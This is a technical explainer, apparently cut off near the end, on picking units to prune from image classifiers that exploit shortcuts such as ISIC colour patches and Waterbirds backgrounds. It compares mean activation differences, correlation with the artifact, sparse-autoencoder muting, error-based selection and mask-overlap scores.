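# Choosing which units to prune from a classifier that relies on a shortcut: activation differences, artifact masks and attribution

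## Shortcuts, units and what pruning a unit does

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can come to rely on anything in those examples that correlates with the label. The best-known case involves photographs of skin lesions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers to separate benign lesions from malignant ones on images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A coloured patch lies beside the lesion in 5,526 of their 11,840 benign training images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones. Every training image with a patch is therefore benign, and a network that learns this will lean towards "benign" whenever a patch appears.

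The patch is an artifact, a visible feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. The lesion is the core feature. A classifier that relies on an artifact to predict a class is using a shortcut. One repair is to find the internal parts of the trained network that are tied to the artifact and switch them off, but it is difficult to know which parts those are.

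The patches seem to come largely from one source. *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018) describes an archive of nearly 14,000 images, of which more than 9,000 showed benign lesions in children and had colour-coded identifier patches. The ISIC Archive lists a collection of 9,251 benign images called "Moles in children". So the patch mostly indicates a photograph's source. Images with patches may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to the patch, such as the age of the skin, which complicates any comparison between the two sets.

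A correlation in the data does not prove that a network uses it. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a classifier used patches by pasting them into 361 malignant test images. Its sensitivity, the share of malignant images that it labels malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. When they painted skin over the patches in benign images, the predicted probability moved towards malignant in 99.7% of them. As a control, they took the malignant images and painted skin over the areas where they had pasted patches. This produced no comparable drop in sensitivity, so the patches themselves caused the drop, not the loss of what they covered.

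The artifact effect is the average change in a classifier's output from adding the artifact to an image. It need not come entirely from the learned correlation. When Nauta and colleagues retrained the network on images with the patches painted out, inserting patches still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest this happened because the patches had become unfamiliar to the network.

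### From an image to a margin

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides over the input and produces one number at every position, high where the input matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map. Here, a "unit" in a convolutional layer means one channel, which is a filter together with its map. In a dense layer, a unit is a single neuron, which produces one number per image instead of a grid.

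Training adjusts the filters to reduce errors on the labelled images, so units come to detect whatever patterns help with that, without anyone choosing them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a unit that located airplanes in a network trained only on scene labels, such as airfield and hangar. A unit that detects coloured patches can arise in the same way.

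The last step from units to classes is simple enough to write out. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe the common design. The network first pools each activation map in the last convolutional layer into one number, F, by averaging over positions. A final linear layer then multiplies each unit's F by a weight for the class in question and adds up the products:

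score for a class = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

This score is the class's logit. (Many networks also add a constant, which makes no difference to what follows.) A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters, and that difference is the margin. Write d for a unit's weight towards "benign" minus its weight towards "malignant". Then

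margin = d₁F₁ + d₂F₂ + d₃F₃ + …

and the probability of "benign" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). A margin of zero means 50%, and a margin of 2 means about 88%. Some two-class networks have only one output, in which case that output is already the margin.

### What happens when a unit goes to zero

Zeroing, the usual form of unit pruning, sets a unit's output to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Other replacement values are possible. If the unit feeds the final linear layer, zeroing it removes the term dF from the margin and changes nothing else.

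The same arithmetic gives the unit's share of the artifact effect. If adding a patch raises one unit's pooled activation by 2.0 and that unit has d = 0.1, it adds 0.2 to the margin. A second unit that rises by only 0.5 but has d = 1.2 adds 0.6. The patch raises the first unit's activation four times as much, but zeroing the second removes three times as much of the artifact effect. If d is negative, a rise in the unit's activation pushes the prediction towards "malignant", so zeroing that unit makes the artifact effect larger.

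Zeroing a unit also has a downside on clean images, meaning images without the artifact. If the unit is active on those images, it contributes to their margin too, and pruning removes that contribution along with the unwanted one.

No such formula holds for units further back in the network. An early unit's output passes through later filters, and most networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Removing an early unit can therefore change a later unit's output from positive to zero, or from zero to positive. Measuring the effect requires setting the early unit's output to zero and running the images through the network again.

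Bau and colleagues zeroed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They zeroed one unit at a time, without retraining, and recorded how well the network could still tell each scene from the rest. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did the most damage detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing those four together cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and zeroing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely moved, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network relied on a few units for most of one judgement and could do without them elsewhere, which is the kind of result that pruning a shortcut needs. However, this is an old network, and its snow and mountain units are hardly artifacts.

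### Two data sets and their groups

Most of the evidence comes from ISIC and a second data set, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest, so the background is the artifact. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still reports results on Waterbirds.

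Crossing the two classes with the two states of the artifact gives four groups in each data set. These are the counts in Le and colleagues' version:

| Data set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | Benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | Malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | Malignant, patch | 0 | 821 (patch inserted) |
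| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |

Published counts for the Waterbirds training set vary slightly. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, which add up to the same 4,795 images.

The two artifacts differ in ways that matter for finding units. An ISIC patch is a compact object that is present in some images and absent from others. A Waterbirds background surrounds the bird and is always either water or land, so no image is strictly clean.

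Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, because the artifact predicts the right class on most images. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and artifact where the classifier does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds and 60.0% on its worst group. They weighted the average by the size of each group in training, which raises it. Le and colleagues, using a small network, ResNet18, report 83% on average and 46% on the worst group for Waterbirds, and 84% and 37% for ISIC.

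Le and colleagues also varied the share of training birds that appeared on the unusual background. ResNet18 classified 84% of waterbirds on land correctly when the share was half for each kind of bird, which left no correlation between bird and background. The figure was 46% at the usual share of 5%, and 22% when training included no such images. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero without those images, so ResNet18 had also learned something about the birds.

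However, worst-group accuracy also reflects errors that the shortcut doesn't cause. The worst ISIC group is malignant lesions with a patch, where the network's accuracy is 37%, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch is only 57%. The 20-point difference is a better guide to the patch's influence than the 37%. Much of the remaining error is probably due to the small number of malignant training images. A method can raise worst-group accuracy without reducing the patch's influence, just by making the classifier predict "malignant" more often.

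### Responding to an artifact and being used

Criteria for choosing which units to prune differ in what they measure. Comparing a unit's mean activation on artifact images and clean images shows whether it is more active when the artifact is present. Comparing its activation map with a mask of the artifact shows whether it responds at the artifact's location. Attribution scores a unit's contribution to an output, from gradients or by passing relevance backwards. It is meant to estimate how much the prediction depends on the unit without removing anything.

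The answers can come apart:

- **Response without location.** If most patches accompany children's moles, a unit that detects young skin will be more active on patch images, while its activation map lights up everywhere except on the patch.
- **Response without dependence.** In a network that cleans up noisy images, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, and finds that restoring them does not improve the output.
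- **Location without dependence.** *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds features that mark image regions important to an aircraft classifier, yet suppressing any one of them changes no prediction.

The aircraft features are latents of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from many latents, only a few of which are active at once. Something similar happens with ordinary units. When Le and colleagues zeroed the last-layer units that focus mostly on the patch, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose only from 37% to 40%.

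*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) states the general point as two steps. A network must extract a representation of some characteristic of the input, and that representation must then influence what the network does downstream. The first step can happen without the second, which in the worked example above corresponds to a unit with a large rise in F and a d close to zero.

Observing activations alone cannot show whether a classifier uses a unit. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) cites a result from the theory of causation that, in general, data from observing a system cannot answer questions about what would happen if one changed it. The paper therefore changes a property of an image, such as fur colour, to see whether the prediction changes. Pasting a patch into an image is also an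 intervention, and it can show that the patch raises a unit's activation. Finding out whether that rise affects the prediction requires changing the unit itself. A unit is therefore causally used if removing it changes the artifact effect.

Even correct answers to all three questions may not be enough to tell whether a unit is safe to remove, because one unit can carry several features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the last-layer neurons of an ISIC classifier and found some that focus on the patch or other irrelevant areas, some that focus on the lesion, and some that do both. One of the mixed neurons highlights the centre of the lesion when there is no patch, but highlights the patch when one is present. Zeroing such a neuron removes part of the shortcut and part of the classifier's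 ability to recognise a lesion. Le and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in 2025. When they removed connections throughout a network that encode the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%.

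## Scoring units by mean activation difference

The most direct way to look for units tied to an artifact is to see which ones become more active when it is present. This needs no gradients and no masks, only a label on each image for whether it contains the artifact. For one layer of a network, the procedure is:

1. Collect a set of artifact images and a set of clean images.
2. Run each image through the network and record every unit's activation map.
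3. Pool each map into one number, F, usually by averaging over positions.
4. For each unit, average F over the artifact images and, separately, over the clean images.
5. Subtract the clean average from the artifact average. The result is the mean activation difference, Δ.
6. Sort the units by Δ, largest first.

Pruning then starts from the top of the list. These steps leave some choices open, and the choices can change the order a lot.

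### Signed or absolute, mean or maximum

Sorting by Δ ranks the units whose activation the artifact increases most at the top. Sorting by the absolute value of Δ also ranks highly the units that become much less active when the artifact appears, such as a detector of bare skin that the patch partly covers. These units can carry part of the shortcut too. Suppose one averages 3 on clean images and 1 on patch images and has d = −0.5, so it pushes towards "malignant". The patch weakens that push, which raises the margin by 1.0. Zeroing the unit removes this part of the artifact effect, but it also raises the margin of the average clean image by 1.5, because clean images lose the whole push. Zeroing a unit that is inactive on clean images leaves their margin unchanged, so sorting by signed Δ is the safer default for zeroing.

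Waterbirds is an exception because its artifact has two states and neither is clean. If water counts as the artifact, land detectors have a negative Δ and fall to the bottom of a list sorted by signed Δ, though the classifier may use them just as much as the water detectors. It therefore makes sense to rank units by |Δ| here, or to take them from both ends of the signed list.

The choice of pooling matters most for small artifacts. In a 7 × 7 activation map, a patch detector that reaches 10 at three positions and stays at zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.61 and a maximum of 10. A unit that responds to skin tone and rises by 0.7 at every position has a mean and a maximum of 0.7. Mean pooling therefore ranks the skin unit above the patch detector, and maximum pooling reverses the order. However, if the network averages the maps before its final layer, that layer receives only 0.61 from the patch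 detector, so the mean is the right number to compare. Maximum pooling is easier to justify in earlier layers, where the next filter takes local values as input, although a maximum is noisier because it depends on a single position.

### From a difference to a correlation

Some methods rank units by the correlation between their activation and the presence of the artifact. This is the mean difference on another scale. Let S be 1 for an artifact image and 0 for a clean one, and let p be the share of artifact images. If a unit averages m₁ on artifact images and m₀ on clean ones, its average over all images is pm₁ + (1−p)m₀. The covariance of F and S is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

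covariance = pm₁ − p(pm₁ + (1−p)m₀) = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀) = p(1−p)Δ

The standard deviation of S is √(p(1−p)). Pearson's correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, so with s for the standard deviation of F over all the images,

r = √(p(1−p)) × Δ / s

Since p is the same for every unit, ranking by correlation means ranking by Δ/s. (Dividing by the pooled spread within the two sets, instead of the spread over all images, gives different numbers but the same order.)

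Dividing by s can reverse a ranking. With equal numbers of artifact and clean images, a unit that rises from 20 to 22 and has a standard deviation of 10 has Δ = 2 and r = 0.10. A unit that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and has a standard deviation of 0.3 has Δ = 0.5 and r = 0.83. The first unit ranks higher by raw difference, mostly because its activations are large.

The raw difference Δ depends partly on the scale of a unit's activations, and larger activations need not mean more influence on the network's predictions. In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes Δ ten times as large but leaves the unit's correlation and every prediction unchanged.

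Correlation has the opposite fault of ignoring how large a unit's activations are. A unit that outputs 0.01 on every patch image and zero on every other image has r = 1, but with an ordinary outgoing weight it barely changes the margin.

### When the class produces the difference

A more serious problem is that artifact images and clean images differ in class. In the ISIC training set, every image with a patch is benign, but only 6,314 of the 7,885 without one are. Consider a unit that averages 1 on benign lesions and 0 on malignant ones, and ignores patches entirely. Its average is 1 on the patch images and 6,314/7,885 = 0.80 on the clean images, so

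Δ = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20

The unit that detects benign lesions gets a positive score even though it detects a core feature. Using correlation instead doesn't help, because r is 0.30 if the unit outputs exactly 1 or 0. A unit that detects malignant lesions has Δ = −0.20, so it ranks near the bottom when units are sorted by signed Δ but ties with the benign detector when they are sorted by absolute value.

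The problem is much worse on Waterbirds, because bird type and background nearly coincide. Le and colleagues count 1,037 waterbirds among the 1,222 training images with water backgrounds, and 55 among the 3,573 with land backgrounds. A unit that outputs 1 for any waterbird and 0 for any landbird, whatever the background, therefore has Δ = 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83, compared with Δ = 1 for a perfect water detector. Pruning the highest-scoring units could easily remove those that distinguish birds along with those that detect backgrounds.

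The simplest remedy is to compare images within one class. Among benign lesions, the benign detector in the ISIC example averages 1 with or without a patch, so its Δ is zero. Where all four groups exist, one can compute Δ within each class and average the two results or, equivalently, draw equal numbers of images from each group. Another option is to measure how strongly each unit responds to the class and to the artifact, then compare the two. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) does this with two selectivity indices, and counts a unit as "class-dominant" if its index for the class is higher than its index for the artifact. With plain mean differences, the benign detector would score 1 for class and 0.20 for the patch, so it would correctly count as class-dominant.

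Even within a class, the two sets can still differ in other ways. A unit that detects young skin, for example, would still have a large Δ because of the children's moles. A stronger remedy is to insert the artifact into clean images and average the change in F over the resulting pairs. Skin, lesion and lighting are then the same in both images of a pair. This also makes the estimate less noisy, since differences between patients cancel.

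Such pairs are easy to make for Waterbirds because its images are already composites, and Le and colleagues' balanced test set shows the same cut-out birds on both backgrounds. ISIC takes more work. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (2025) describes using a background-removal model to cut patches out of unused training images, then layering them onto malignant images by hand, with sizes, colours and locations that follow the training images. This care is necessary because a unit may respond to signs of crude pasting instead of the patch itself. An inserted patch also covers whatever was under it, which alone can change a unit's activation.

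### Muting latents that correlate with the artifact

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use the correlation version to repair classifiers without retraining them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer and compute the Pearson correlation between each latent and the presence of the artifact. They then zero out the 1% of latents with the highest correlations and pass the reconstructed activations to the unchanged final layer.

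They use latents because, they argue, ordinary units often mix the artifact with core features, so muting units directly would reduce performance catastrophically. The claim about performance seems too strong in general, since average accuracy on ISIC rose from 84% to 85% when Le and colleagues zeroed patch-focused units.

Ahsan and colleagues tested ResNet50 and AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network. They compared muting with retraining the final layer on the same labelled images, a method called deep feature reweighting. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups:

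| Network and data set | Original | Retrained, 25 | Muted, 25 | Retrained, 200 | Muted, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Muting produces large gains for ResNet50, and 25 images per group are enough to achieve them in full. Retraining needs about 200 to match it. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting reaches only 41.2% with 25 images per group, compared with 58.4% for retraining, and it remains worse with more labels. Retraining also does better on ISIC once there are 200 labels per group. The test sets contain only 100 images per group, so each figure has a sampling error of about four or five points, but most of these gaps are much larger.

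The equal group sizes remove the class confound, since a unit that responds only to class has a correlation of zero in a balanced sample. Ahsan and colleagues also ran the within-class version, with 25 images from each of two groups of the same class. ResNet50 still reached 74.3% on ISIC, using only benign lesions, and 81.8% on Waterbirds. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the Waterbirds images were all waterbirds or all landbirds.)

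With 100 labeled images, the correlation of an unrelated latent varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the highest of a few thousand such latents would reach roughly 0.35 by chance. A latent that reliably detects patches should have a correlation well above that, so this few labels are enough to find it, though a latent that only weakly tracks the background might not stand out.

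As Ahsan and colleagues mute more latents, accuracy rises sharply, then stays level until over 70% are muted. They take this as a sign that shortcut and core features are stably separated, and note the practical advantage that nobody has to tune the percentage. But the flat curve also means that muting the latents between the top 1% and the top 70% makes little difference to accuracy, whatever their order. Many of these latents may be almost never active, or may duplicate one another. If so, the plateau reflects how much of the autoencoder the classifier can do without, and provides little evidence about the ranking.

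The paper reports no control that mutes the same number of latents at random, which would help to separate these explanations. The results table also has no row for activations passed through the autoencoder with nothing muted, although imperfect reconstruction could change accuracy by itself. Muting a random 1% of latents would be unlikely to produce the 41-point rise on ISIC, so the top of the ranking probably contains latents that the classifier uses. The average over the four groups also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%. But the paper does not report the artifact effect, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from a weaker influence of the patch and how much from a general shift towards "malignant".

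Two other methods for sparse autoencoders change the score itself. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru et al., 2025) compares a latent's whole distribution of values in two groups of images instead of just its means. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the two sets of values after sorting each. If the artifact shifts every value by the same amount, this distance equals |Δ|. If the artifact spreads the values out without changing their mean, Δ is zero but the distance is not.

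They applied it to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, to remove gender from its representations of celebrity photographs while keeping hair colour. Selecting latents this way left less gender bias in image retrieval than selecting them by the weights of a linear classifier trained to predict gender. However, zeroing the selected latents lowered worst-group performance on hair colour from 0.75 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a single direction built from the same latents lowered it only to 0.63. Ahsan and colleagues found muting harmless on ResNet50, but that result does not carry over to every model and attribute.

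Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, multiply Δ by the similarity between the latent's direction and CLIP's representation of the artifact's name, then rank the latents by the absolute value of the product. The method needs no labels because CLIP sorts the images by whether they match the name. After they removed the directions of the top latents from images that seemed affected, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose from 42% to 68%. On Waterbirds it rose from 32% to 69% with a larger CLIP model, but only from 41% to 53% with a smaller one. They suspect that "land background" is too varied for a short description to capture, and that a colour patch may take fewer latents to represent. The similarity factor helps confirm that a latent concerns the artifact, but it does not measure whether the latent affects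 the choice between classes.

### Using the classifier's errors in place of artifact labels

All of these scores require someone, or some model, to determine which images contain the artifact. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the classifier's own mistakes instead. For each class and each unit in the layer before the final one, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

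where all the images belong to that class. They mark a unit as biased if δ is above zero for any class, set the marked units to zero, and retrain the final layer on batches with equal numbers from each class. They take absolute values of the activations first, and use medians because outliers affect them less than means.

Errors can serve as a proxy for the artifact. If a classifier relies on backgrounds, most of the waterbirds it misclassifies will be on land, so a unit that detects land will be more active on misclassified waterbirds than on correctly classified ones. Comparing within one class also avoids the class confound. Le and colleagues' ResNet18 correctly classified 46% of waterbirds on land and 91% of those on water. With equal numbers of each, 86% of the misclassified waterbirds would be on land, against 34% of the correctly classified ones. A unit that outputs 1 for land and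 0 for water would then have a difference in means of 0.52, about half of what true background labels would give.

Zheng and colleagues also derive the rule from a simplified model. Each input has a core part and an artifact part. The artifact part agrees with the label with probability p, which is close to 1, and otherwise points the opposite way. The network is linear. If the core part is much noisier than the artifact, the network leans on the artifact, and most correct predictions come from inputs where the artifact agrees with the label. Most errors come from inputs where it disagrees. Write g for how strongly a unit responds to the artifact's direction and μ for the size of the label. The artifact then contributes about +μg to the unit on correct predictions and −μg on errors, so that

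δ ≈ −2μg

For the class with the positive label, a positive δ thus picks out units with a negative g. For the other class, it picks out units with a positive g, so a rule that combines both classes, as NeuronTune does in practice, would mark units that respond to the artifact in either direction. This fits the examples Zheng and colleagues show, in which the units marked for waterbirds mostly respond to land backgrounds and those marked for landbirds mostly respond to water.

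According to a second theorem, zeroing these units and retraining brings the network closer to an unbiased one. The theorem assumes that every unit responds about equally to the core feature and the artifact, which rules out units that detect only a patch. Only the network's weight on the core feature improves, while its total weight on the artifact stays the same. For example, if p is 0.95 and the artifact has almost no noise, the weights start at about 0.1 on the core feature and 0.9 on the artifact, and end at 0.9 on both. The classification of an image whose artifact disagrees with its label goes from clearly wrong to borderline. Accuracy on the worst group can therefore improve in this model without any reduction in the artifact effect.

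With ResNet50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 92.2%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. On the CelebA celebrity photographs, where gender correlates with hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.1%. Retraining on balanced classes without zeroing any units gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so the zeroing accounts for a good part of the gain. These results depended on identifying the units on held-out images. When training images were used instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 78.0%, possibly because the network had memorised the answers.

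Another test on CelebA varied how strongly the marked units were suppressed. Multiplying their activations by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 left worst-group accuracy between 71.5% and 73.1%, about the same as with no suppression (73.0%). Setting them to zero raised it to 87.3%. This makes sense because retraining can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the outgoing weight five times as large, but no weight can restore an activation that is always zero.

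As in Ahsan and colleagues' work, the baseline is no zeroing rather than zeroing random units. A random control would be especially useful here because the default threshold is so low. A unit unrelated to the errors has an even chance of a positive δ in each class, so in a two-class task it has about a three in four chance of being marked. Some of the benefit might come from retraining on fewer units, regardless of which ones they are.

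The method also needs images on which the artifact causes the classifier to make mistakes. The ISIC training groups contain none, since no malignant lesion there has a patch. Le and colleagues' ResNet18 correctly classified 99% of benign lesions with a patch and 92% of those without. A patch detector would therefore have a δ of zero or below, and NeuronTune would keep it. Zheng and colleagues did not test ISIC, but the method would probably fail there unless someone added malignant images with patches.

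### The missing outgoing weight

Δ measures only a unit's output, not what later layers do with it, however carefully one chooses the images. Two units with the same activations get the same score even if one has a large d and the other has a d of zero. NeuronTune has the same limitation, since it uses the classifier's predictions only to sort the images.

In the last layer of a network that averages its activation maps, multiplying Δ from inserted pairs by d accounts for the unit's influence. Earlier layers need a different estimate of that influence. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), which studies detectors of faked images, counts a unit as a shortcut neuron only if it is both sensitive to the method of forgery and critical to the decision between real and fake.

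## Scoring units by overlap with a mask of the artifact

A mean activation difference discards where in the image a unit was active, but location can separate a patch detector from a young-skin detector with the same Δ. A mask marks which pixels belong to the artifact, so each unit can be scored by how well its activation map matches the mask.

### Network dissection

The usual procedure comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They wanted to name what each unit detects, so they assembled images with masks for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to objects and whole scenes. For one unit and one concept, the steps are:

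1. Run every image through the network and keep the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels form the unit's own mask, M.
5. Compare M with the concept's mask, L, over the whole data set.

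The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

IoU sums the intersection and the union over all images before dividing, so images where the concept is large count for more. Bau and colleagues label each unit with the concept that gives it the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

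They also asked people whether the labels fit. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions. The method therefore seems more trustworthy in later layers, where units respond to objects and not just to simple textures.

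In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues raised the share of positions above the threshold to 1%. They also replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel, which let them test 1,825 concepts.

### From naming units to finding them

Network dissection finds the concept that best fits each unit. For pruning, one can instead rank the units by their IoU with the artifact's mask. This works even for artifacts that the original method cannot identify because its data set lacks them.

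*An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) describes a search of this kind on a single image. The user marks a region of a mammogram, and the program highlights the units whose activation maps overlap it with an IoU above 0.2. The user can then look at other images that activate those units.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, went on to remove the units they found. They worked on networks that generate images, where an "artifact" is a visible defect in the output, such as a distorted church. They sorted 2,000 generated images by hand into normal and defective and trained a classifier on them. They then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions behind a network's output, to produce approximate masks of the defects, and averaged each unit's IoU with the mask over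 all the defective images.

Zeroing the top 20 units in one layer removed a shadow from a generated church but left a hole in the wall of another and a texture error in a third. Zeroing 15 units picked by eye as related to the texture error removed it, so the top 20 had missed some of the responsible units. Zeroing more units from the list also shrank defects but degraded the trees and the building. These results do not transfer directly to classifiers, because a generator's units help to draw the defect, while a classifier's units only respond to it. They do show that a ranking by overlap can miss responsible units even when the units at the top are relevant.

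The score also depends on which images the sums include. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, applied network dissection to chest X-rays, with medical apparatus among the concepts, and summed only over images that contain the concept. For pruning, it is better to include the clean images too. The ISIC neuron described earlier highlights the patch when there is one and the lesion when there isn't. It can score as well as a pure patch detector if both the threshold and the sums cover only patch images, but if they cover all images, its activation on lesions counts against it.

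### The ceiling on IoU

The threshold fixes the size of the unit's mask, and this limits the IoU that even a perfect detector can reach. Let t be the share of all pixels in the unit's mask, m the share in the artifact's mask, and I the share in both. Then

IoU = I / (t + m − I)

The intersection I cannot be larger than the smaller of the two masks, so the maximum IoU is the smaller mask's share of pixels divided by the larger mask's share. Suppose a patch covers 5% of the image in the 41% of ISIC training images that have one. Patches then fill about 2% of all pixels. With t = 0.5%, the maximum IoU is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which a unit reaches only if every pixel in its mask lies on a patch.

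| Artifact's share of all pixels | Highest IoU, unit's top 0.5% | Highest IoU, unit's top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The last row roughly matches Waterbirds. About a quarter of the training images have water backgrounds, so if the background covers 80% of each image, water fills 20% of all pixels. At the 0.5% threshold, no unit could then pass the usual cut-off of 0.04, however well it detected water.

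The first row may explain why the airplane unit in VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, even though it detects them well. Bau and colleagues could tell photographs of airplanes from those of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy by checking whether the unit's peak activation exceeded a threshold. They computed IoU from the unit's top 1% of positions, so if airplanes filled 0.1% of the pixels in their scene images, 0.09 would be close to the maximum of 0.1.

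A unit's IoU is therefore weak evidence of whether it detects the artifact, both when the IoU is low and when it passes the cut-off. In the ISIC example, an unrelated unit would score about 0.004, and a unit reaches the cut-off of 0.04 when just 19% of its mask lies on patches. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the activity of units said to represent a concept often coincides only weakly with that concept. The ceiling explains only part of this weakness. For a unit to represent a concept, he also requires that removing the unit takes away the concept's role in the prediction, which IoU can't establish.

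The ceiling matters less for ranking. If every unit's mask covers the same share t, IoU rises whenever I does, because t and m are constant. Ranking by IoU over the whole data set then gives the same order as ranking by I/t, the share of the unit's mask that lies on the artifact. The two rankings can differ when the sums leave out clean images, or when one averages a separate IoU for each image, as Tousi and colleagues did, because units then differ in how much they mark.

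### Choosing the threshold

Changing the threshold can change the ranking. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied the threshold t from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5% they missed some objects, while at looser thresholds more units matched colours, textures and large regions. For example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold both best match the colour brown.

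*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes a similar test on 100 random units, with thresholds from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations. Wide ranges again favoured colours, and narrow ones favoured objects. This is partly because a larger mask overlaps more with everything. The paper's main explanation is that a unit can respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

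If that is right, overlap at a single strict threshold is an unreliable guide to pruning. A unit's strongest 0.5% of activations might fall on patches and the next 5% on lesions. At the strict threshold it looks like a patch detector, but zeroing it removes the response to lesions too. Computing the overlap at several thresholds would at least reveal such units. It would also help to include a threshold where t is close to m, since the ceiling there is 1 and a unit has to cover the whole artifact to reach it.

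### The neuron spurious score

For the shortcut problem specifically, Le and colleagues introduced the neuron spurious score in 2025. For one unit in the layer before the classifier's final layer, they:

1. Use Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the regions that activate the unit in an image.
2. Keep the part of the heatmap above a threshold, which gives a highlighted area B.
3. Divide the part of B that lies inside the artifact's mask by the whole of B.
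4. Average the result over 50 training images.

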